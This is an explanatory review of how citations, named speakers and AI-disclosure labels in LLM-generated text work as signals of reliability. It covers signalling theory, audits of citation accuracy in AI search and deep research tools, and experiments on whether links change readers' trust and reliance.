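# Citations, named voices and AI labels in AI-produced text, and whether readers rely on them

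## What authenticity signals are and when they carry information

An authenticity signal is a visible feature of a text that readers may take as evidence of where the text came from or whether it is faithful. Signatures, bylines and footnotes have long served this purpose. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text on request. Their output often has similar features, such as links under an answer, speakers' names in a summary, or a notice that AI was involved.

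A citation links a statement to a source that should support it. A working link to a real page on the right topic can still fail to do so, because the source must support the statement when read in context. Voice attribution identifies whose words or opinions a passage gives, by quotation, paraphrase or byline. Disclosure is a notice that AI wrote, edited or helped with a text. Citations and names mostly encourage belief, but one reader may take disclosure as a warning and another as a sign of candour.

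A text's citations, named voices and AI label can all be accurate while the text misrepresents a person. In an invented example, a shop owner says at a public meeting that she might back a new bus lane but is frightened for her shop. The council has an LLM summarise the meeting, and the summary says that she "backs the bus lane while noting concerns about trade". It links to the minutes, names her and carries an AI label. All three signals are accurate, since the minutes contain her remark, she is the person who spoke, and an AI system wrote the summary. But the summary changes "might back" to "backs", so a councillor using it to count supporters would include her. It also turns her fear for her own shop into a concern about trade, worded as an official might put it. These changes are examples of distortion, which is a change in a person's meaning, strength of opinion, tone or manner that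 the person did not intend.

### Trust, reliance and verification

That councillor might believe the summary, act on it, or check it, and researchers measure these separately. Trust is a reader's belief that a text is accurate or its producer dependable, and studies usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is acting on a text, for example by adopting its answer, and it becomes overreliance when the answer is wrong. Verification is opening a source or looking elsewhere to test a statement. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise LLM answers in real conversations, takes the distinction between trust and reliance from human-factors research, which defines trust as an attitude under uncertainty and reliance as a behavioural choice. According to the paper, conversation logs record what users say next but show little of their private beliefs and later decisions.

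Experiments can get closer, but they measure different things. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compared tools for judging AI answers, measured trust with a self-report scale and reliance as the rate at which participants accepted generated answers as correct. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) counted how often participants took the LLM's response as their final answer, and used interaction logs to see whether they followed the links it provided or searched the internet themselves. A finding on one measure does not carry over to the others. A citation could raise trust ratings without changing how often readers click links, and a high rate of reliance is not a problem if the answers are right.

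*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) questions whether checking an AI's answer implies a lack of trust. Much of the theory grew up around decision-support systems, whose users often cannot check anything at the moment of decision. A chatbot user can look a fact up, regenerate the response or ask for the reasoning, so checking might be a routine that has little to do with distrust. However, the paper also notes that the earlier work it reviews never directly tested whether trust reduces verification in everyday chatbot use. People's own accounts suggest that they check more selectively. A quarter of the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) described checking according to the expected consequences of an error, and one explained, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". A reader who followed that rule would not check the bus-lane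 summary, because it is clear and nothing about it seems wrong.

### How much a sign can tell a reader

Suppose the councillor sees the link but does not open it. How much more confident should the mere presence of a citation make a reader? Call a text "sound" if it faithfully gives what its sources contain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives:

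P(sound | citation) = P(citation | sound) × P(sound) ÷ [P(citation | sound) × P(sound) + P(citation | unsound) × P(unsound)]

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 texts are sound, so a reader who hasn't checked for a citation can put the probability that a text is sound at 80%. Suppose also that 95% of the sound texts, or 760, have a citation. If 30% of the 200 unsound texts, or 60, also have one, then 760 of the 820 texts with citations are sound, and seeing a citation raises the probability to about 93%. If 90% of the unsound texts, or 180, have one, then 760 of 940 are sound, and seeing a citation raises the probability only to about 81%.

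| Unsound texts with a citation | Probability that a text with a citation is sound | Probability that a text without one is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93% | 22% |
| 90% | 81% | 67% |
| 95% | 80% | 80% |

Sound texts include citations at the same rate in every row. Citations lose their value as evidence because more unsound texts include them. As the last column shows, a missing citation also changes from a strong warning to a weak one.

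Adding more signals helps less than one might expect. A signal's effect on the reader's estimate depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 95 to 30 in the first row (about 3.2) and 95 to 90 in the second (about 1.06). Starting from odds of 4 to 1 (80%), three independent signals with the weaker ratio raise the probability only to about 82%. Signals that come from one automatic process are not independent. If the council's system puts a link, a name and a label on every summary, faithful or distorted, the ratio is exactly 1 and a reader can learn nothing about distortion from their presence. A councillor can still use the link to check what the shop owner said, but only by opening it.

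### What keeps a sign off unsound texts

Economists have a theory of why a sign might stay rare in cases that lack the quality it indicates. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who can see applicants' education but not how productive they are before hiring them. He described signals as shifting the employer's conditional probabilities, and hiring experience as updating those beliefs from prior to posterior, as in the citation example.

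In his numerical example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A level of education y costs the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least y\* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who reaches the threshold nets 2 − y\*, which is less than the 1 they would get without education whenever y\* is above 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − y\*/2, which is more than 1 whenever y\* is below 2. So for any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, and the employer finds its belief confirmed.

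If we extend Spence's example so that a new tool cuts the first group's cost to y/2 as well, everyone reaches any threshold below 2, the employer finds that educated workers are no better than average, and education stops counting as evidence. Spence's general condition is that the cost of a signal must be negatively correlated with the quality it stands for; otherwise everyone invests in it alike. He added that a characteristic may be a signal for some types of job and not for others, because its cost can track one capability and not another. In a citation, for example, a working link to the minutes is hard to supply for a meeting that never took place, but it is as easy to supply for a summary that has dropped a hedge as for a faithful one. The link can thus be good evidence that there was a meeting and no evidence that the summary is faithful to what people said there.

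A signal can be honest without burdening the sender, provided that false use would. Popular versions of the theory wrongly hold that the honest signal itself must be a burden, like a peacock's tail. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) gives a toy model in which an animal can advertise any quality up to its true one without harm, but dies if it exaggerates, so every signal is honest. The paper's real-life counterpart is the black bib of the male sparrow, which takes very few resources to grow and indicates fighting ability. Other sparrows can test it by starting a fight, and they attack birds that exaggerate. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) generalises the result, showing that signalling at an honest equilibrium can leave the sender no worse off, or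 even better off.

A citation is more like the bib than the tail, because it is easy to produce and the threat of punishment keeps it honest. A scholar needs a minute to write one, but an invented one can end a career, because anyone can look it up. This deterrent works only if somebody checks and somebody bears the consequences. Lachmann and colleagues expect costly signals to replace easily produced ones in one-time interactions, for properties that receivers cannot verify, and where the gain from deception exceeds the likely punishment. They also observe that listeners punish selectively. A buyer whose car does 20 miles per gallon will be furious with a dealer who promised 30 but will hardly mind one who promised 10. In the bus-lane case, the shop owner has cause for anger but may never see the summary, and the councillor who reads it has lost nothing that he or she would notice.

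LLMs disrupt both safeguards, the cost of producing the sign and the accountability of whoever produces it. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) lists three qualities that make a signal seem costly, and so credible. It is hard to fake, verifiable and self-sacrificing, as a handwritten apology is compared with a text message. The paper argues that generative AI may undermine all three in writing. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) emphasizes accountability. A fluent, confident human speaker risks a reputation, which suffers over time if the confidence turns out to be misplaced. A model trained toward what readers prefer can sound just as fluent and confident without that risk.

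A written signal can lose its value in this way, as Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap*. They studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send employers a short written proposal and a price, and used an LLM to score how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before LLMs were widely used, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After LLMs spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and the platform's records show that tailoring no longer predicted success among those hired. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert simulated an extreme case, the earlier market with no written signals at all. In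 that simulation, workers in the top fifth of ability were hired 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

The employers on Freelancer.com found out whether the job succeeded. Spence's theory relies on this kind of feedback to correct employers' beliefs after each round of hiring. Readers of AI text often get no such feedback. The councillor, for example, will learn of the lost hedge only by opening the minutes or hearing from the shop owner. Readers without feedback may keep giving a signal the weight it used to deserve. That would fit the main finding of *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages even though generative AI is widely used.

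### Judging by quick cues

Few readers calculate anything when they see a link. Instead, they may apply a simple rule to something easy to see, such as who is speaking. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, called this heuristic processing and distinguished it from systematic processing, in which people work through a message's arguments. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) give a communicator's credentials as a typical cue. Heuristic processing takes less effort but is less reliable, so Chaiken expected people to use it when being right matters little to them. In her first experiment, students read either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Those who expected to discuss the topic later responded to the number of arguments and ignored the speaker's likability. Those who expected to discuss something else did the reverse.

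Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, saw a weakness in this design. The number of arguments can itself be a quick cue, because readers can notice that there are many without weighing any of them. The same is presumably true of a row of links. They therefore held the number constant and varied the quality. In the experiment, 145 students heard strong or weak arguments for requiring seniors to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The students believed the proposal came from either a national commission led by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. Argument quality mattered more when the exam was to begin the following year, while expertise mattered more when it was ten years off. The expert source produced significantly more agreement than the school class only in the ten-year condition. Kruglanski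 and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, later disputed that there are two distinct processes, but the experimental pattern holds either way.

Work on epistemic vigilance, the mental mechanisms people use to guard against misinformation from others, reaches a similar conclusion. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, reject the idea that people are simply gullible. They compare listeners to pedestrians in a crowd, who walk without fear because they are half-consciously watching where everyone else is going. A good informant has to be both competent and benevolent, and these qualities vary with the topic, the audience and the occasion. Tracking them takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions, and they spend very little effort on information that isn't relevant to them. Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, applied the heuristic approach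 to the credibility of digital media.

Chaiken suggested that people build their rules from past experience. "Texts with sources are usually reliable" is a sensible rule for someone who learned it when few unsound texts had sources. If 90% of unsound texts later have sources, the same person applies the rule just as easily and with the same confidence, even though the original reason for trusting it no longer holds.

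Caring about the answer only partly protects readers from relying on a source's credibility. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* varied task importance, source credibility, and whether the message was strong, weak or ambiguous. When the task mattered, participants judged clear messages on their content and could set the source's credibility aside if the content contradicted it. If the message was ambiguous, credibility still shaped their attitudes, even though they read carefully. "Backs the bus lane while noting concerns about trade" is similarly ambiguous because it leaves unclear how firm the backing is and how serious the concerns are. A conscientious councillor could study the sentence closely and still conclude from the name and the link that the support is firm.

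## What a citation in an AI answer asserts, and how often it holds

How much trust an unopened citation deserves depends partly on how it got into the answer.

### How a citation gets into an answer

An AI system can write a citation from memory, retrieve sources before it writes the answer, or write the answer first and then search for sources to attach.

An LLM without web access can still write a reference, because references follow a rigid format that it has learned from its training text. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model combines real authors' names, a plausible title and a prestigious journal or conference into an entry that looks authentic. The entry is often correct when the paper is famous and appears many times in the training text, but a reference to an obscure paper may describe one that does not exist.

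Retrieval largely removes that danger. The system searches first, adds the pages it finds to the model's input, and has the model write from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Google says its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, work this way. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) write in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that the design is meant to make every claim traceable to a specific retrieved page. The pages exist, because a search has just found them, but the model can still make errors when it writes. It may fill a gap from memory, merge two pages into a claim that neither contains, or reword a cautious sentence as a firm one, with the link still attached.

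A system that writes a sentence first and then searches for a page to cite can choose one that shares the sentence's topic and vocabulary but doesn't support it. Saxena and colleagues compared citing during writing with citing afterwards and found a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness, according to *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026).

Readers cannot see which route produced a link, and researchers also struggle to tell. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, graded Google's AI Overviews on health questions against criteria written by physicians. Overviews without citations earned 40% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39%. Scores did not rise when the cited pages supported more of the text. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the pages may be out of date, that Google's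 model may rely mostly on its training, or that it may write the answer first and then look for pages that agree. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. If either of the last two is, the links show where a reader could look something up, but not necessarily where the answer came from.

Deep research tools, which search the web many times and write long reports with citations, may pass the material through several AI agents in turn before the final text appears. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares this to a game of telephone and traces each unsupported sentence in a report to the agent that introduced the error.

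### Four tests of a citation

A citation can pass or fail four tests, each harder than the one before:

1. Existence: there is such a source.
2. Relevance: the source is on the statement's topic.
3. Support: the source contains what the statement reports.
4. Fairness: the statement keeps the source's strength and context.

The citation in the bus-lane summary passes the existence test because its link opens the minutes, and the relevance test because the minutes record a discussion of the bus lane. Whether the minutes support the summary depends on who is checking. The shop owner spoke about backing the lane and about her worries, so a checker looking for matching facts might accept "backs the bus lane while noting concerns about trade". A stricter checker would object to "backs". The summary fails the fairness test outright because it drops her "might" and softens her fear.

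Strictly, fairness is part of support, because support depends on context. In practice, auditors usually break a text into single statements and look for each one in the source, so they can miss a change of emphasis. Software can check whether a page exists by requesting it, but judging fairness takes someone who has read the passage and understood what the speaker meant.

### References to works that do not exist

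*GhostCite* includes the largest test of references written from memory. The researchers asked 13 LLMs, most of them released in 2025, for references in 40 fields of computer science, 10, 20 or 30 at a time. Software looked for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and counted a reference as invalid if it found no close match. Of the 331,809 references it could read, 50% were invalid. The rate ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's. It rose with the supposed publication year, from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, a year that the models' training text barely covered. When the researchers showed the same models 100 references, half of them valid, the models judged 38% correctly on average, below the 50% expected from guessing.

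The test was harsh because the prompt required an exact number of references and ruled out an empty list, so a model that could identify only six suitable papers still had to supply ten. Turning on web search made no consistent difference, but the researchers used a third-party service to do it, which they warn may not have activated each company's own search tools.

Far fewer invalid references reach print. The team ran its software on 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers, published between 2020 and 2025 at eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530 citations, which sixteen assistants checked by hand. More than half were valid, and others pointed to non-academic sources such as websites. That left 739 invalid citations, about one in 3,000. The assistants could not find the cited work for 603 of them, and the other 136 had errors such as a wrong title. The 739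 invalid citations appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. The share of papers with an invalid citation averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but the researchers say their data cannot establish the cause. People made such errors long before LLMs. One incorrect title for a real paper appeared in 16 papers, and it probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. The audit matched only titles, so it could not detect a real paper cited for something it does not contain.

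For the final part of *GhostCite*, the team surveyed researchers and received 94 usable responses:

| Group | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 86 who answered the question on AI use | Use AI tools in research | 87% |
| 75 AI users | Cite papers suggested by AI without reading them | 17% |
| 75 AI users | Meet invented citations often or very often | 41% |
| All 94 | Copy ready-made reference entries without checking | 41% |
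| 30 reviewers | Do not check references thoroughly | 77% |
| 30 reviewers | Have never suspected a fake reference in a submission | 80% |
| All 94 | Consider peer review weak at catching citation errors | 74% |
| All 94 | Strongly support automated reference checks | 70% |

The respondents were volunteers recruited through social media and emails to conference authors and committee members, and the figures for reviewers come from only 30 people. The researchers also suspect that respondents exaggerated their diligence. Scholars have reason to fear being caught with an invented citation only if somebody looks it up, and most of these reviewers say they don't do so thoroughly. Almost all respondents (91%) held authors mainly responsible for accuracy.

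In May 2026, the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom by its two editors and deputy editor. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* reported in September that at least nine of its 31 references named articles that do not exist or gave wrong journals or authors. John Skrentny, whom the editorial credited with an article in the *Journal of Higher Education*, told the site that he had never submitted one there. The editorial also paraphrased a real article by Melanie Baak and colleagues but credited it to a nonexistent paper by Brendan Cantwell. Anyone who looked up the Cantwell paper would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the point was invented too.

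The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the authors for details to verify the references. Their answers did not resolve its concerns, and it retracted the editorial on 12 November, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026). The false references are therefore well documented, but it is only a suspicion that an AI tool produced them, based on LLMs' known tendency to invent references of this kind.

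In the second case, *Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted a paper that falsely cited six scholars, and its editor wrote to the six to tell them. One of them, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, said in Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) that she suspects most hallucinated citations are never discovered.

### How often the source backs the statement

Citation recall and citation precision are two standard measures of how well citations support an answer. Recall is the share of the answer's statements that their citations fully support. Precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

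Suppose an answer makes ten statements. Three have no citation, six have one each, and one has two, for eight citations in all. Five of the six single citations fully support their statements. One citation in the pair also gives full support, and the other is irrelevant. Six of the ten statements are fully supported, so recall is 60%. Six of the eight citations support their statements, so precision is 75%. Either measure can make a system look better than it is if reported alone. An answer that makes ten statements and cites one supporting source for one of them has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%.

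Nelson Liu and colleagues used both measures in an early audit of generative search engines, which Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) describes. They put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat and had crowd workers judge the responses. Average recall was about 50% and average precision about 75%. The statements that workers rated most fluent and useful tended to have the least support, so readers who judged sourcing by the quality of the prose would have tended to trust the wrong statements. Liu explained that the engines did well when they could copy directly from web pages and struggled when they had to combine several. Sentences stitched together from copied text read badly but stayed close to their sources, and smoother sentences had often departed from what their sources said.

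By 2026, leading AI systems that search the web usually cited real pages on the right topic. Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC had 14 LLMs write research reports and tested the citations. For each of the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. The cited page supported the facts in the statement much less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models were not reliably better on this measure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on Sonnet 4.5.

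More research made matters worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, meaning searches and similar actions, that two of the models could make for a report:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Over the same range, at least 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. Someone who checked that a few links opened would have noticed no difference between the best and worst reports. The researchers think models mix up facts from different pages when they have many to combine, which resembles what Liu saw in 2023.

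The absolute figures depend heavily on the counting rules. Onweller and colleagues' software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the link may not have been meant to cover them all. An LLM made the judgements, after calibration against a human review of 50 to 100 of them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier benchmark in which citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.

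Two careful audits of Google's AI Overviews, which reach more than two billion people, produced very different results. In one, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026, split them into 98,020 single claims, and had an LLM compare each claim with the cited pages. They found 11% of the claims unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about the rest of the 11%. The 11% figure may be too high, because the researchers could not read social media and video pages. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the figure would be about 5%.

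Agnoli and colleagues got a far worse result when they submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026. A classifier called HallOumi found support for only 47% of the statements with citations. Because HallOumi was stricter than human coders, the researchers corrected the estimate to 57%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. One overview told the parent of a child who had bumped their head to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. Counting these as unsupported, as citation recall does, lowers the corrected share to roughly 40% of the factual statements that the researchers could assess.

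The subject matter does not explain the gap, since health was the best category in Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's audit, with 95% of claims supported, though from only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues point to their harder questions and different checking software. Harder questions can explain only part of the gap, because even their simplest ones had an uncorrected rate of 52%. Another likely reason is that the earlier audit compared each claim with every page cited anywhere in the overview, while Agnoli and colleagues used only the pages attached to each statement. An overview can therefore do well in the earlier audit even if its links are in the wrong places. The stricter method is closer to what readers experience when they click the link beside a sentence.

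These figures can't be compared with Liu's to show a trend, because the systems, questions and judges all changed. The AI start-up Oumi, which developed HallOumi, made a more direct comparison for the *New York Times* by running 4,326 Google searches with an older and a newer model behind the overviews. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, correct answers rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. But among the correct answers, the share that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Google said that the study had "serious holes", and the levels call for caution because HallOumi is strict. Still, the result shows that answers can become more accurate while their citations become less useful for checking them.

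A reputable source is little assurance that a claim is supported, either. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that the share of supported claims was largely independent of the credibility of the cited sites.

### Whether the statement keeps the source's strength

Few audits measure fairness separately, but it seems to be a common failure once the easier problems are solved. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that STORM, an academic forerunner of deep research tools, had about 85% recall and precision. STORM's remaining errors were mainly inaccurate paraphrases and connections that the sources did not make. It rarely invented sources.

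The labels that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used show how a headline figure can leave out such errors. They called a claim "clear" if a cited page stated it directly and "vague" if a page supported it only in broader or less specific terms. In one "vague" case, an overview gave an expected finishing time for the 2026 Oscars, but the page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony. The researchers counted vague claims, which made up 4.4% of the total, as consistent with their sources. They reserved "incorrect" for direct contradiction. "Backs the bus lane" does not directly contradict "might back the bus lane", so they would probably have labelled the council's summary vague and counted it as consistent.

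Splitting the summary into single claims would hide more of the problem. One claim would be that the shop owner backs the lane, and another that she has concerns about trade. Each matches something in the minutes. But she mainly conveyed that she was frightened and undecided, and neither claim includes that, so the audit would find no errors.

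## Whether citations make readers trust AI answers

A careful reader should give an unopened link little weight if many links in AI answers fail to support the sentences they accompany. Two experiments from the spring of 2024 found that links raised trust ratings slightly. Some researchers have concluded, mainly from these experiments, that bad links raise trust as much as good ones, but the evidence for this is weaker than the experiments' abstracts suggest. Experiments that recorded which answers people adopted had different results.

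### How much a link adds to a rating

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each type ten questions of their choice into a website, which passed them to ChatGPT and cut the replies to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Each citation was a number in square brackets, and its web address appeared when the participant hovered over it. The software found the cited pages by searching Google for the finished answer, so they matched its topic, but ChatGPT hadn't used them to write it. In a random version, the web addresses came from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

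Ratings averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five was well within chance, so the extra citations had no clear benefit. Having any citation raised ratings by about a sixth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings spread. Question type mattered about as much, with answers to factual questions scoring 0.37 points higher than others.

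Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 American adults and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They used the text of Google's AI Overviews for nine questions, on topics from gun control to vaccination. One group of 785 people saw the text with clickable links, and another of 814 saw it without them. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings to measure trust.

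Links raised trust by 0.09 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points. Marking uncertain statements in colour lowered trust by 0.16 points. The effect of links on trust was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics: jobs lost to AI, civilian oversight of the police, and policies against inflation. The effect was larger among people without a college degree.

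Both experiments collected many ratings from each person, which makes the results look more certain than they are. One person's ratings tend to be similar, so ten ratings from one participant provide less evidence than one rating each from ten participants. Li and Aral did not account for this in their main comparison of the groups, which gave a probability of less than 1 in 1,000 that such a large effect on trust would arise by chance. When they ran a check that reshuffled whole participants between the groups, the probability was 3 in 100. The effect is probably real, but the evidence for it is moderate.

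The code that Ding and colleagues published does not account for correlation between ratings by the same participant. If two ratings by the same participant had a correlation of 0.3, the margins of error in their results should be almost twice as wide. The overall effect of citations would still be distinguishable from zero, but only narrowly.

### Whether a bad link works as well as a good one

Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that citations increased trust even when they were random, but their regressions, which adjust for participants' backgrounds, give this claim little support. Trust was 0.39 points higher with valid citations than with none, and 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by only 0.13 points over no citations, and the regressions do not test whether this difference is distinguishable from zero. A rough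 calculation from the group sizes and the spread of the ratings suggests that it could easily be due to chance.

The lower score for random citations is also puzzling. Participants could tell a random citation from a valid one only by moving the mouse over its numeral, which they did for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. For so few answers to lower the average by 0.27 points, participants would have had to mark each of them down by almost three points. But the answers whose random citations they checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Most of the difference must have come from elsewhere. The 87 people who got random citations may have been harsher judges than the 110 who got valid ones, or may have asked questions that ChatGPT answered less well. With the wider margins of error, the difference would no longer be statistically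 significant. It is therefore unclear from this experiment whether random citations raise trust as much as valid ones or not at all.

Li and Aral compared good and bad links more directly, because each participant in the group with links saw some answers with good links and some with a bad one. For seven of the nine answers, they prepared a second version by replacing one link and leaving any others in place. The replacement was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. Answers with a bad link scored 0.02 points lower on trust, a difference that chance could explain. But the data would also fit a true penalty of about 0.05 points, which is more than half of what links added. The result shows that readers tend to miss a single bad link, but they might still trust an answer less if all its sources were invented.

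Google's answer about fighting inflation was a more extreme case, though an accidental one. It recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. Li and Aral left this answer out of the comparison between good and bad links because it had no sound version. Yet inflation was one of the three topics on which links significantly raised trust, so readers trusted a wrong answer more when it cited a source, even though the source was about the opposite problem.

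A broken link looks the same as a working one until somebody clicks it. Li and Aral found no sign that participants noticed the bad links, even on the first answer, where they spent the most time. Readers who don't check the links can't trust an answer more because its links are good, so these results are better evidence of how seldom people check than of how they judge what they find.

### When readers have to settle on an answer

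In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta answered four of the eight correctly. Half of its replies included three links, and half included a paragraph of explanation. The links were all real and relevant, and the pages they led to were mostly accurate. The researchers let participants open the links but told them not to search the web.

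The table gives the results for replies without an explanation:

| | Theta right, no links | Theta right, links | Theta wrong, no links | Theta wrong, links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who adopted Theta's answer | 67% | 73% | 78% | 68% |
| Confidence in their own final answer (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.50 | 4.92 | 5.43 |
| Rating of Theta's justification (1–7) | 2.58 | 4.45 | 2.81 | 3.90 |
| Minutes spent on the question | 1.05 | 1.24 | 0.89 | 1.39 |

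Links made participants more likely to adopt right answers and less likely to adopt wrong ones. The difference between these effects was statistically significant, but Kim and colleagues do not list the increase for right answers as significant on its own.

The table also shows that ratings can mislead. When Theta was wrong, links raised participants' ratings of its justification by more than a point, but fewer participants adopted its answer. A researcher with only the ratings would have concluded that links make wrong answers more persuasive.

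Links helped less when Theta also explained its answers, as most chatbots do. With an explanation, links reduced the adoption of wrong answers from 83% to 77%. This roughly offset the harm done by the explanation, since 78% adopted a wrong answer that had neither links nor an explanation.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from people who opened the links. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one link still answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but opened none and about 20% when there were no links. More careful participants may have been more likely to open links, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one.

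Some participants responded to whether an answer had links at all. In written comments, 29 said they had rejected an answer because it had no sources, and others said they found answers with sources more credible. Another 45 said they had disagreed with Theta when a source contradicted it.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that lays out the evidence for each claim in AI answers about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the AI less when they used the tool than when they used an ordinary interface, but their reliance on the AI did not measurably change. One explanation in the paper is that participants were short of time and did little editing. With so few people, the test could also have missed a modest change in reliance.

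### Trust as the absence of monitoring

If people can rate an answer highly and still reject it, their behaviour may be a better guide to trust than their ratings. Ding and colleagues take this approach from the philosopher Annette Baier, who they say treats trust as "anti-monitoring". For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't watch the repair. They used this idea to predict that a citation would raise trust because readers could check the answer, even if they never did, and that readers who did check would trust the answer less than those who didn't.

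Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they looked at, which fits the second prediction. When they looked at random citations, they also trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (averages of 7.55 and 7.73). But there were few answers with random citations that participants looked at, so the failure to find a difference does not show that they trusted the two kinds of answer equally.

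The measure of checking was also weak, because hovering over a citation numeral showed only a web address, not the page itself. Of the participants who saw five citations per answer, 58% hovered over at least one during the experiment, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Some may have done so by accident, and five numerals gave participants more chances to do that as well as more sources to explore.

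Readers who deliberately check an answer may trust it less either because they already doubted it or because of what they found. Kim and colleagues' data suggest that what readers find lowers their trust at least some of the time. Participants who opened links rated Theta's justification lower than those who did not, by 0.25 points when Theta was right and by 0.79 points when it was wrong. If participants had clicked only because they generally distrusted AI, the two gaps should have been similar. Participants could have sensed which answers were wrong before they clicked, but this is less likely because Theta's wrong answers to these questions tended to seem more plausible than its right ones.

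Li and Aral's results fit the theory less well. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer than people who did not, and trusted it more. If they spent the extra time inspecting the sources, monitoring and trust rose together. Li and Aral also counted clicks, but they included every click on the page, even those on the rating scales, so the count is a poor measure of how much people checked the sources.

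*Signals, Evidence, and Context* classified how users replied to chatbots in 489,283 real exchanges. Only 1.3% of the relevant answers contained a written web address, while 32% appealed to research, reports or experts. Users were generally more likely to question or dispute answers that made such appeals. Chatbots may make them more often on disputed subjects, so the appeals did not necessarily cause the suspicion. Still, the finding does not suggest that naming an authority is enough to stop users from questioning an answer.

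The definition also doesn't separate trust from other reasons for not checking. A reader may not click a link because they trust the answer, already know it, don't care about it or have no time. These reasons all look the same in a record of clicks.

### Trust before and after readers learn the truth

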